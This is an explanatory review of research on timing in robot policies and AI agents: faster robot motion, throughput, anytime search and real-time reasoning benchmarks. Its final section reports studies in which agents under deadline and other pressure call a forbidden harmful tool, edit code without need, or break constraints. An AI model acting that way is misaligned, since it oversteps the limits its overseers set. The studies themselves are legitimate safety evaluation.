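The condition for success is therefore a small $\omega_L$, meaning that little happens during the delay that would have changed the choice. In a fully predictable world, $\omega_L$ is zero. It is large if, for example, a ball may bounce either way during the delay. More practice cannot remove the resulting loss, although a later observation can reduce it. The denominator further increases the loss when delays are long. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and chunks of 50 actions, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the loss from an early choice by about 3, and a delay of 40 steps by more than 10.

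## What happens when a policy is made to move faster

A program can make a robot arm move faster than the people who demonstrated its task by sending the same actions at shorter intervals or by merging neighboring actions into larger ones. At double speed, for example, merging replaces two 1 cm moves with one 2 cm move. In theory, the hand follows the same path in half the time.

In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) sped up LIBERO's human demonstrations by merging actions, then replayed them in the simulator without a policy. The replays completed the task 97.6% of the time at the original speed, 81.6% at 1.5 times the speed and 67.5% at double speed. The merged commands added up to almost exactly the same movement as the originals, so most of the extra failures probably came from the physics of the arm and the objects.

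### Why the same path fails at higher speed

A robot policy usually outputs only targets, which a low-level controller turns into motor torques, and the arm lags somewhat behind the targets. Jing and colleagues trained a policy at settings up to four times normal speed and measured the gap between the requested and actual movement in each step. The gap grew from 3.8 cm at normal speed to 14.6 cm at the fourfold setting. The arm never moved faster than about 1.6 times normal speed, and success fell from 96.6% to 34.3%. In some failures, the hand shot past the object before the policy could correct it.

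The gripper doesn't speed up with the arm. If it takes 10 control steps to close, which is within the range Chen measured, an arm moving at double speed gets through 20 planned steps in that time instead of 10. Just before a grasp, the planned movement is about 3.8 mm per step, so the hand is nearly 4 cm past its planned position when the gripper closes. That is about the size of the objects in LIBERO, so the grasp can slip.

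Contact with objects is another problem. *RoboPace* (Shirasaka, Ohkawa et al., 2026) notes that a human hand yields when it touches something, while a robot making the same movement may overshoot or hit too hard. A policy trained on recordings of human hands can therefore be too fast near contact even at its original speed. Away from contact, the robot could often move faster than the person did.

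A faster arm also travels further between observations. An arm that replans every 0.4 s moves 8 cm between plans at 20 cm/s and 16 cm at 40 cm/s. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that this change in spacing gives the policy inputs unlike its training data, especially where the path turns. When they merged a trained policy's actions to speed it up on ten simulated tasks, success fell from 89% to 80% at a setting of 1.5 and to 61% at a setting of 2.

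FreeSpeed takes large steps when the policy's planned path is straight and returns to roughly normal steps when it turns. It slows at turns because people hesitate and adjust when they grasp or place something, which tends to put more turns in the planned path at those moments. At a setting of 2, success stayed at 89%, but the robot was only 1.35 times faster, compared with 1.48 times for plain merging.

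### Counting successes per hour

Someone running a robot in a factory may care more about how many tasks it finishes in an hour than about its success rate. Chen measures throughput, the number of successes per 1,000 control steps:

$$\Theta = 1000 \times \frac{P}{T},$$

where $P$ is the success rate and $T$ is the average length of an attempt, including failed ones.

Chen's method, path-preserving time scaling, adds up the planned movements that each faster step covers. It also returns the arm to normal speed while the gripper moves, and starts each new chunk at the point the robot has already reached. To choose a speed, Chen ran $\pi_{0.5}$ in 150 simulated episodes at each of three settings. Every failure lasted until the time limit of 280 steps, so the other quantities in this table follow from the success rates and throughputs:

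| Speed setting | Success | Steps per successful attempt | Successes per 1,000 steps | Successes per hour | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 97.3% | 100 | 9.27 | 667 | 19 |
| 1.5× | 93.3% | 76 | 10.39 | 748 | 54 |
| 2× | 88.7% | 63 | 10.14 | 730 | 93 |

At 1.5 times normal speed, the robot fails more often but finishes 12% more tasks an hour. Each success takes 24 fewer steps, while the extra failures add only about 12 steps per success. At double speed, successful attempts are even shorter, but the additional failures take more time than this saves, so the robot finishes fewer tasks an hour than at 1.5 times speed.

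Chen also derives a break-even success rate, $P^*$. A faster setting finishes more tasks only if its success rate is above

$$P^* = \frac{P_1 T_f}{T_1 + P_1\,(T_f - T_s)}.$$

Here $P_1$ and $T_1$ are the success rate and average attempt length at normal speed, and $T_s$ and $T_f$ are the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the faster setting. For double speed,

$$P^* = \frac{0.973 \times 280}{105 + 0.973 \times (280 - 63)} \approx 0.86.$$

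The measured 88.7% is just above the break-even rate, so double speed gave higher throughput than normal speed in these runs. The advantage disappeared on a separate set of test episodes, where success at double speed was 83%, below the break-even rate of 84.1%. Throughput in those episodes was 8.02 at double speed, 8.30 at normal speed and 10.48 at 1.5 times normal speed.

Chen therefore used 1.5 for the main tests of $\pi_{0.5}$ on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The full method succeeded 95.0% of the time, the same as ordinary asynchronous execution at normal speed, and had 33% higher throughput. Part of this gain came from a quicker way of computing each chunk. When both versions used it, faster motion raised throughput by 28%. Removing the gripper rule lowered success from 93.5% to 86.0% on two of the groups. With moving targets, speeding up gave no clear gain, and only about 48% of attempts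 succeeded at either speed.

### When throughput misleads

The 12% gain comes with nearly three times as many failures per hour. In Chen's simulator, a failure wastes only the time until the limit, and the next attempt starts immediately. With a real robot, someone may have to pick up the object and restart the task. Based on the figures in the table, if this takes more than about 13 seconds per failure, the robot finishes more tasks at normal speed than at 1.5 times normal speed.

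Chen notes that such costs would change the break-even rate. However, some failures can't be expressed as reset time. If a robot serves hot drinks, the number of people it scalds matters regardless of how many cups it delivers.

Average completion time is even more misleading, because it usually leaves out failed attempts. In *RePace*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) sped up demonstrations in several ways before training a policy on them. On LIBERO, a method called VOLT had the quickest successes, averaging 87 steps against 151 for the original policy, but it succeeded only 79% of the time, against 97%. When Lee and colleagues counted each failure as taking the full time limit, VOLT took more steps per success than the original policy.

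RePace measures which observations a higher speed would drop, then uses a language model to choose the speed for each part of a demonstration. With failed attempts included, it needed about 20% fewer steps per success than the original policy. On a second benchmark of kitchen tasks, where the original policy succeeded only 68% of the time, the reduction was less than 2%.

### Going faster than the demonstrations

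*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes what the policy predicts as well as the timing. When a person steers a robot arm remotely, the controller is often soft so that the motion feels smooth, and the arm lags behind the commanded position. A policy trained on the commands learns targets that suit the lag in the demonstrations, but the lag changes with speed. SAIL therefore trains the policy on the positions the arm reached, and uses a stiffer controller to follow them closely.

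A stiff controller also follows every jerk in the plan. To keep the plan smooth, SAIL steers each new chunk to agree with the end of the last one, unless the arm is so far from its target that the old plan is unreliable. It slows the robot where the path is intricate or the gripper is about to open or close. It also limits the speed so that the robot doesn't use up a chunk before the next one arrives.

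In simulation, SAIL lifted an object at 4.0 times the demonstrated speed without a failure, and stacked blocks at 3.5 times with 98% success. On a precise task called Square, it reached only 1.2 times. The simulated arm had no torque limits, so a real arm might not reach the higher speeds. SAIL doesn't account for how objects behave at higher speed, and in one task the arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

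On real robots, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues ran seven tasks ten times each, with the speed set to five times normal. SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 trials, compared with 34 for an ordinary policy at the same setting, and its actual speedup ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 times. It stacked cups in four of ten trials and folded a shirt in three. It did worse than the ordinary policy at wiping a whiteboard, perhaps because the stiff controller works poorly during sustained contact. The paper reports no real-robot trials at normal speed, so it's unclear how much the higher speed reduced reliability.

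In the SAIL paper's main score, a success that takes $t$ seconds earns $1/t$ and a failure loses $1/t_{\max}$, where $t_{\max}$ is the time limit, so the penalty for failing is small when the limit is long. On the Square task, an ordinary policy sped up by a fixed amount succeeded 55% of the time and SAIL succeeded 86% of the time, but the ordinary policy scored slightly higher because its successes took about half as long.

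Shirasaka and colleagues use a program that predicts when a robot's hand is about to touch something, based on the arm's geometry and the wrist cameras, and limits the hand's speed at those moments. The rest of the time, the arm moves as fast as its speed and acceleration limits allow. On a real two-armed robot, this method succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for moving slowly throughout, and it finished four of five commands in about half the time. Speeding up the whole motion mostly failed. This suggests that much of the trade-off between speed and accuracy occurs around contact.

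### Telling the policy how much time it has

People in a hurry often change how they do a task, for example by sliding a cup across the table instead of lifting it. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, trained policies that can do this too. Their method, time-aware policy learning, uses reinforcement learning and gives the policy two extra inputs, the remaining time $T^{\text{left}}$ and a time ratio $tr$. The remaining time counts down as

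$$T^{\text{left}}_{t+1} = T^{\text{left}}_t - \Delta t \times tr_t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the control step. A ratio of 1 asks for the fastest feasible execution, and 0.5 allows twice as long. If a task takes at least 4 seconds and the schedule allows 8, the policy's clock starts at 4 and runs at half speed.

Training goes like this:

1. An ordinary policy learns the task.
2. Further training rewards it for finishing early. The resulting fast policy shows how quickly the robot can do the task and how violently the objects move when it does.
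3. A network with the two time inputs learns to copy the fast policy.
4. This network trains at ratios from 0.2 to 1. It loses reward for finishing early or late, and a limit on how fast the objects may move becomes stricter as the ratio falls.

The limit on object motion matters because a policy could otherwise waste the extra time, standing idle and then rushing at the end.

Jia and Chen trained separate policies for placing or stacking cubes, pouring grains, opening a drawer, and handing an object to a moving vehicle on schedule. At a ratio of 1, the real robot placed a cube in 3.25 seconds, compared with 6.24 seconds under the ordinary policy. It slid the cube while grasping it and half threw it into the box.

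They then made the tasks harder than in training and allowed twice the minimum time. The time-aware policy stacked cubes in 9 of 10 trials, poured 40 grains in 8, although it had trained with only one grain, and opened a weighted drawer in all 10. The ordinary policy succeeded in 1, 0 and 6 trials, respectively. In simulation, slowing the ordinary policy by splitting each movement into smaller ones barely helped, so the improvement came from acting differently, not just moving more slowly. Very slow motion can also cause failures. Some grains stayed in the cup when the time-aware policy poured too cautiously, and Jing and colleagues' policy succeeded only 75.8% of the time at a quarter of normal speed, partly because it hesitated around objects without grasping them.

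In the disturbance test, the robot had to deliver a box to the vehicle after 7.5 seconds, and the researchers pushed the box as the gripper approached. The time-aware policy grasped the box again, sped up and succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, with an average timing error of 0.45 seconds. The ordinary policy failed every time, but it had less training as well as no information about the deadline, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time inputs.

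A simulated stacking test separates these factors better. After a push displaced the cube, a policy given the time inputs but no reward for punctuality behaved much like the ordinary one. Rewarding punctuality helped when there was time to spare. Only the full method, which also limited object motion, stayed close to schedule at every ratio.

### Speeding up afterwards or training for speed

Changing the speed after training needs no new demonstrations and leaves the policy untouched. The alternative is to train on several speeds. Jing and colleagues retimed the demonstrations and added the desired speed to the written instruction, so one policy could run at any of them. In the following LIBERO results, the real speedup counts successful attempts only:

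| Method | When the speed changes | Real speedup | Success at normal speed | Success when faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, setting 2 | After training | 1.35 | 89% | 89% |
| Chen, setting 1.5 | After training | 1.39 | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Jing and colleagues, setting 1.5 | In training | 1.37 | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Jing and colleagues, setting 2 | In training | 1.58 | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | In training | 1.57 | 97.5% | 92.5% |

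The policies and some of the tasks differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. Both approaches reach a speedup of about 1.4 with almost no loss of success, but in the two cases where the speedup is nearly 1.6, success falls by 5 to 8 points. This suggests that the simulated arm and its controller account for much of the limit on speed. SAIL reached higher speeds with a stiffer controller and no torque limits, which fits that explanation. The limit also varies by task, and in the best case Hu and colleagues reached 2.5 times normal speed without losing success.

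Training a policy at several speeds may also make it more reliable. On a real arm, the policy that Jing and colleagues trained this way succeeded in 88% of 50 trials at normal speed, compared with 80% for one trained at a single speed. When a vision-language model chose the speed during the task, success rose to 96% and the robot was 1.21 times faster. Each increase in success amounts to only four trials, so it could be due to chance.

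Only Jia and Chen's method learned a different way of doing the task when time was short. It needs a reward and a simulator of the task, and their policies received object positions from printed markers instead of inferring them from camera images.

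## How long to think before acting

A robot policy's inference latency depends mostly on its hardware and the size of its network. Other systems can vary how long they compute. A game program can search further ahead, and a language model can write more reasoning before it answers. More computation usually leads to a better choice, but the environment keeps changing while the system computes.

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that can stop at any moment with a usable answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. For example, a route planner might find some route within a millisecond and then keep looking for shorter ones. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to decide when to stop. As Muppidi and colleagues summarize it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost. In symbols,

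$$\mathrm{VOC}(t) = \mathbb{E}[Q(a_t)] - Q(a_0) - C(t),$$

where $a_0$ is the action the system would take now, $a_t$ is the one it would take after computing for a further time $t$, $Q$ measures how good an action is, and $C(t)$ is the cost of the time used.

Extra computation usually helps less the longer it continues. Muppidi and colleagues compared Go programs on a small board that simulated 16, 32, 64 or 96 lines of play per move. Their average scores were 0.31, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.78, where 1 means winning every game. Suppose each extra simulation per move takes time worth 0.004 points. Going from 32 to 64 simulations then gains 0.19 points and takes time worth 0.13, so it is worthwhile. Going from 64 to 96 takes the same amount of time but gains only 0.08 points.

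In practice, a system can't determine the result of a computation before running it. Estimating the result to decide how long to think also takes time, and a long estimate uses up the time it was meant to save.

### A small network that sets the search length

Muppidi and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small network, called a gate, to choose the search length. The gate runs in a tiny fraction of the time the search takes.

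The search is Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current state, estimates the value of the state it reaches, and updates the averages along the way. At each state $s$, it follows the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a neural network initially assigns to the action, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is larger for actions that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program takes the action it has tried most often, so it always has an answer ready.

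In Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris in which the piece keeps falling, each decision has four steps:

1. The gate receives the game state, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of the state's value. It picks a search length $k$ of one to four frames.
2. The search begins, with 32 simulations per frame. It steps its own copy of the game through the $k-1$ moves that the reflex policy will make, and plans from the state in which its own move will take effect.
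3. The reflex policy makes those $k-1$ moves in the actual game.
4. In the last frame, the game applies the move that the search found, and the gate chooses again.

The number of simulations per frame is the same for every $k$, so the gate only changes how they are grouped. In four frames, the system can make either four moves from short searches, or three reflex moves and one move from a search four times as long.

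The gate learns by reinforcement while the planner stays fixed. Let $V(s_t)$ be the total reward the system can expect from state $s_t$ onwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. It satisfies

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right].$$

The expectation is over the search lengths the gate might choose. The sum is the reward that arrives during the $k$ frames, and the last term is the value of the state that follows them. The equation penalizes thinking only through reward that is lost, as when a ghost catches Pac-Man during a search, or delayed. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99 in Pac-Man and Tetris, so if no reward arrives in the meantime, a four-frame search is better than a one-frame search only if it leads to a state worth at least 3.1% more.

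Muppidi and colleagues also tested the gate in two board games, Hex and Go, in which the board waits but each simulation uses up the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the remaining moves. These are the averages over 100 episodes:

| Game | Best fixed search length | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2149 | 2370 |
| Real-time Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
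| Speed Hex (expected score) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In Hex, always choosing the longest search did slightly better than the best fixed length in the table, at 0.46.

The Tetris result is the most convincing. In a second evaluation, the same gates scored 2246 in Pac-Man, 44.0 in Tetris and 15.2 in Snake, which reduces the lead to about 5% in Pac-Man and 2% in Snake. Hiding the game state from the Pac-Man gate in that evaluation raised its score to 2379, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

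### Why the gate hurries near ghosts but not on crowded boards

In Pac-Man, the gate chose the shortest search when the nearest ghost was close and the longest when the ghost was far away. In Tetris, it did almost the opposite, using the shortest search on nearly empty boards, where there was little danger, and searching for two or four frames when the stack was about 12 rows high on a 20-row board.

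Both patterns fit the value of computation. When a ghost is nearby, a four-frame search leaves the next three moves to the reflex policy, and one bad move can be fatal. When the ghost is far away, little can go wrong in three frames. In Tetris, the stack doesn't change while the program searches. The piece falls one row per frame, and there is usually still room to steer it above a 12-row stack. A badly placed piece can leave a gap that causes trouble for the rest of the game, so the gain from searching is large. On an empty board, waiting also carries little risk, but searching gains little because almost any placement will do.

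In Snake, the gate mostly chose the shortest search, but it searched further ahead when the snake had few safe ways to continue. Three-frame searches rose from 3.2% to 13.5% of its choices just after the snake ate and grew. In Hex and Go, the same gate mostly chose the search that needed the least computation when it had 300 ticks on the clock, and spread its choices more evenly when it had 4,100.

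The researchers also ran the game on one graphics card and the search on another, so the game kept running during the search. At 9 frames a second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest of three types of card handled Tetris at 8 frames a second, but it missed about half of its deadlines at 12 frames a second.

The main limitation is that the planner has a perfect simulator, so it can calculate exactly where the game will be after the reflex moves and what each move would lead to after that. A robot has no such simulator for a pedestrian or a sliding cup. If it used a learned model of the world, its predictions would get worse as the search got longer, so long searches would probably lose some of their value. Muppidi and colleagues leave this to future work.

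### Language models with tokens as the clock

Language models can also choose how long to think, but their reasoning usually produces no action until it ends. Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games by Wen, Ye and colleagues, tests how much this matters. Each game advances one step after a set number of tokens (32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000), so the results don't depend on the hardware. On the service they used, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so even the tightest setting allowed about three minutes per move, which is high pressure only for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it acts.

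They compared three kinds of agent, using models from the company DeepSeek:

- The reactive agent uses V3, a model that answers without extended reasoning, and chooses one move per step.
- The planning agent uses R1, a reasoning model, and writes a plan of several moves. The game applies default moves until the plan is ready.
- AgileThinker runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption, and near the end of each step V3 receives the latest game state and whatever R1 has written so far, and chooses a move.

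Each agent played 32 times per setting, with eight versions of the game and four runs of each. A score of 1 is the best result that any agent achieved. These are the averages over the three games at medium difficulty:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

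The planning agent failed because its plans were out of date. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about the first step when the snake had already moved, and the finished plan steered the snake into a wall. The reactive agent always moved on time but didn't look far enough ahead. It went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. When Wen, Ye and colleagues made the games harder but kept the time limit at 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

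AgileThinker uses more computing than either agent alone, but this explains little of its lead. When the two models had to take turns on the same hardware, its average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. It does need tuning, since V3's best share of an 8,000-token step was about 5,000 tokens in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two. With only 500 tokens, V3 didn't have enough time to use R1's reasoning.

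AgileThinker's lead also depends on the models. Wen, Ye and colleagues repeated the test on the hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with or without extended reasoning. At 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 and the reactive agent 0.42. At 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker averaged only 0.39, and the reactive agent beat it overall and in two of the three games.

### Cutting the reasoning short

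Wen, Ye and colleagues let the reasoning model R1 think until it had nearly reached a limit of 4,000 tokens, then demanded an answer. It scored 0.01, far below the 0.39 of V3, which does no extended reasoning.

Tree search can stop early because it keeps track of which move looks best so far. A reasoning model may spend thousands of tokens working out where each car will be before it compares any moves. If the program cuts it off partway, it often hasn't chosen a move, so the agent does nothing. R1 produced useful moves mostly when its reasoning fit within the token limit. In the cooking game at medium difficulty, it scored 0.66 with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 0.00 with 4,000. AgileThinker avoids this problem by having a second model turn the unfinished reasoning into a move.

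Stating the limit in advance helped only a little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a setting for how much it should reason, but it often exceeded that amount. In the road-crossing game, it scored 0.93 with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 0.00 with a limit of 4,000. It scored 0.12 with reasoning switched off.

Training can teach a model to answer at the cutoff, but the answers may be poor. Schneider and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in this way, and compared it with one trained on paused games and one trained by their own method. They then counted how each model failed at a Frogger task that none had trained on, in which the frog must cross the road and come back:

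| Training | Tokens per update | Hit while not acting | Wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Paused games | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced answer at cutoff | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Forced answer at cutoff | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Their method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Their method | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The forced answers removed every failure from acting too late, but at the fastest setting most games ended in a wrong move instead.

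Their method lets the model set the length of its reasoning and changes the training in three ways. First, the game keeps running while the model reasons. Second, each new game state enters the model's context immediately, even during reasoning, so the model can revise its decision. Third, the game starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per update, and speeds up during training. On familiar Snake tasks at 50 tokens per update, adding new states during reasoning raised the score of a model trained on running games from 0.55 to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the game raised it further to 0.85. Adding new states helped much more at 200 tokens per update, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94.

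Schneider and colleagues' method also did much better than AgileThinker, which earned an average of 18% of the available reward on the unseen tasks. The comparison is a little unfair because AgileThinker used the small model trained on paused games, which had never learned to be brief. Schneider and colleagues' method is limited too, because it slows down the environment at the start of training, which is impossible in the physical world.

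### Whether stronger models solve the problem

The most capable models of 2026 still struggle with tasks that continue while they think. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, and 75% when the games paused for each action. The model and games were the same throughout, so most of its failures at normal speed came from being slow. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 of a sample of 20.

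Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested 12 models on 50 tasks, including live auctions, ticket sales and video games. The best success rate was 44%. Both groups also varied how much the models reasoned:

| Model and tasks | Clock | Success, low reasoning effort | Success, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 100 visual games | Normal speed | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 100 visual games | 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
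| GPT-6 Astra, 100 visual games | Paused | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5, 50 tasks | 64 tokens per second | 44% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, 50 tasks | Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3, 50 tasks | 64 tokens per second | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 tasks | Normal speed | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 tasks | Paused | 42% | 58% |

This is what the value of computation predicts. Extra reasoning improved the results whenever the games paused, because the delay did no harm. When the games kept running, the harm from the delay could cancel or exceed the gain. Kimi-K3's results show that more reasoning can still help under time pressure. However, results for individual models are uncertain, because with 50 tasks a difference of 8 percentage points is only four tasks.

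Models also fail to adjust their reasoning to the time they have. In a board game with 10 seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed. Tang and colleagues had another model classify 2,326 failed attempts. It attributed 19% to misjudging how long to reason, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. Speed alone doesn't prevent these failures, since the fastest models rarely reasoned for too long but had a larger share of failures from misjudging when to act.

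A system can also give itself time to think by stopping, but this can slow its next action. In *DrivingBench* (2026), language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which keeps moving while the model thinks as long as a command is still running. Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a motion command, and the car had typically travelled about 4 m since the last image the model had received. Claude Fable took 22.2 seconds and drove in a stop-and-go fashion. The car turns its steering wheel only once it is rolling, so most of a steering change took 4.0 seconds from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers rarely specify whether a robot holds still, continues its last command or retreats to a safe state while its model reasons.

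### Thinking before the clock matters

A slow model can also think in advance, for example by writing a fast program that chooses the moves. When Wen, Ye and colleagues had R1 do this, it worked in the road-crossing game but less well in the other two, because road crossing has few possible states. Only the time and the player's lane matter, so a standard search can check every sequence of moves. The road-crossing programs scored about 0.95 when R1 had at least 16,000 tokens per step, but 0.35 when it had 4,000, presumably because the game moved on while R1 was still writing.

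Snake has no such compact solution. The programs scored 0.21 at 32,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.96 for choosing moves directly. One program searched only five moves ahead, so it missed traps further off. In the cooking game, the programs relied on simple rules about what the cook was holding. If the cook had an onion and every pot was full, the cook stood still instead of putting the onion down and serving the soup. R1 also wrote programs with conflicting priorities, which made the cook switch back and forth between goals.

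Stronger models gain more from this approach. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code during their games, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna improved only from 1% to 5%. For the moving keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 ms. Astra's pass rate was 75% when the games were paused. Much of the remaining gap is probably because such scripts are hard to write when a program can't reliably extract the relevant information from the image.

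The other option is to write instructions for a faster model. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which picks from a list of choices in about half a second. Both received text descriptions of the games. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5.

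The researchers then used the slow model to teach Jev between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved moments in paused games, and wrote short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev also practised with draft instructions at full speed, and the researchers kept a new version only if it raised Jev's score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 on test tasks that had not been used in this process, with gains in all six games.

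The practice seems to have been essential. After one round, instructions based only on Jev's recorded failures left its score at 13.1, while the full method raised it to 19.4. The final instructions also raised the average score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four-fifths of that gain came from one obstacle-avoidance game. As Pan and colleagues point out, the teacher needs to return to a saved moment and try something else, which may be impossible outside a simulator.

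## How language-model agents behave when told a deadline is near

A deadline stated in an agent's input can lead the agent to break its rules, even when it has unlimited time to compute. One likely reason is that developers train agents to finish tasks. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini still edited the correct code about half the time. A prompt that let them abstain cut this to 27% and 15%, respectively, but the agents then also left most half-fixed bugs alone.

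A deadline should affect an agent most when the permitted way to do a task is slow or blocked. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that must not book flights but gets a request that only a flight can meet in time. The agent should refuse, but Jiang and Tang suspect that agents treat refusing as failing. A time limit can also leave too few steps for required safety checks. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang stretched planning tasks beyond fifty steps or made the tools unreliable. The agents satisfied fewer of their constraints, even though no message urged them to hurry. This fits the explanation, but the agents may also have done worse because the tasks were harder.

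### A permitted tool that always fails

PropensityBench, the test by Sehwag and colleagues, blocks the permitted route completely. Each run goes like this:

1. The agent gets a job, a task and a set of tools, including one permitted and one forbidden way to complete the task. The instructions describe the harm that the forbidden tool would do.
2. Every correct call to the permitted tool returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the call.
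3. The agent has up to 12 turns. If it gives up or runs out of turns, it gets a message that adds pressure, and another 12 turns.
4. There are 12 such messages, each stronger than the last. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through the final round, which can take 156 turns.

The score is the share of runs in which the agent calls the forbidden tool at least once. The tools are simulated, so calls cause no real harm. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and agents that copy themselves or gain power over other systems.

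Each scenario runs separately under six kinds of pressure. Five use messages about time, financial losses, shrinking computing resources, threats to replace the agent, or offers of more authority. In the sixth, which Sehwag and colleagues call "evaluation awareness", the agent reads that fewer people are checking its actions.

They tested 12 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. These are the results for seven of them, with the average for all 12:

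| Model | No pressure | All six kinds | Time pressure only | All six kinds, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
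| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 64.2% |

Time pressure is about as effective as other kinds of pressure, whose averages range from 42.8% for offers of authority to 49.0% for financial losses. Results differ far more between models than between kinds of pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved almost identically without pressure, but under time pressure one used the forbidden tool five times as often as the other.

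The last column shows the results when the forbidden tool had a name that didn't sound harmful. Its function was unchanged, and the instructions still identified it by name and warned of the consequences, but o4-mini used it nearly four times as often. This suggests that some models avoided the tool largely because of alarming words in its original name. Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the tool hardly changed, since it already used it in most runs.

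Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, and more than 99% of the time the models said they weren't, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these results. The models' most common justification for using the tool was that the task required it. This is only weak evidence that agents prioritize finishing the task, because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

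### What the pressure figures measure

The score of 46.4% applies to a situation in which the permitted tool never works, someone keeps sending increasingly urgent messages, and the only safe options are to keep trying or give up. It isn't a general rate at which agents with deadlines break their rules. Agents at work can often ask a person for help. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions that included this option, GPT-5 referred 31.3% of cases to a person when there was no pressure and 54% to 72% under various kinds of pressure.

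The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of the messages and repeated failure. The no-pressure figure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the pressure figures cover up to 13 rounds. Some agents would probably have tried the forbidden tool eventually even if the later messages had been neutral reminders, but the comparison doesn't include such reminders.

The timing of the failures gives limited evidence about their cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of runs before any pressure message and in another 27% right after the first message or in the turns that followed. A neutral reminder seems unlikely to have caused such a jump. For o4-mini, the corresponding figures are 7% and 2%, so the first message had no obvious effect.

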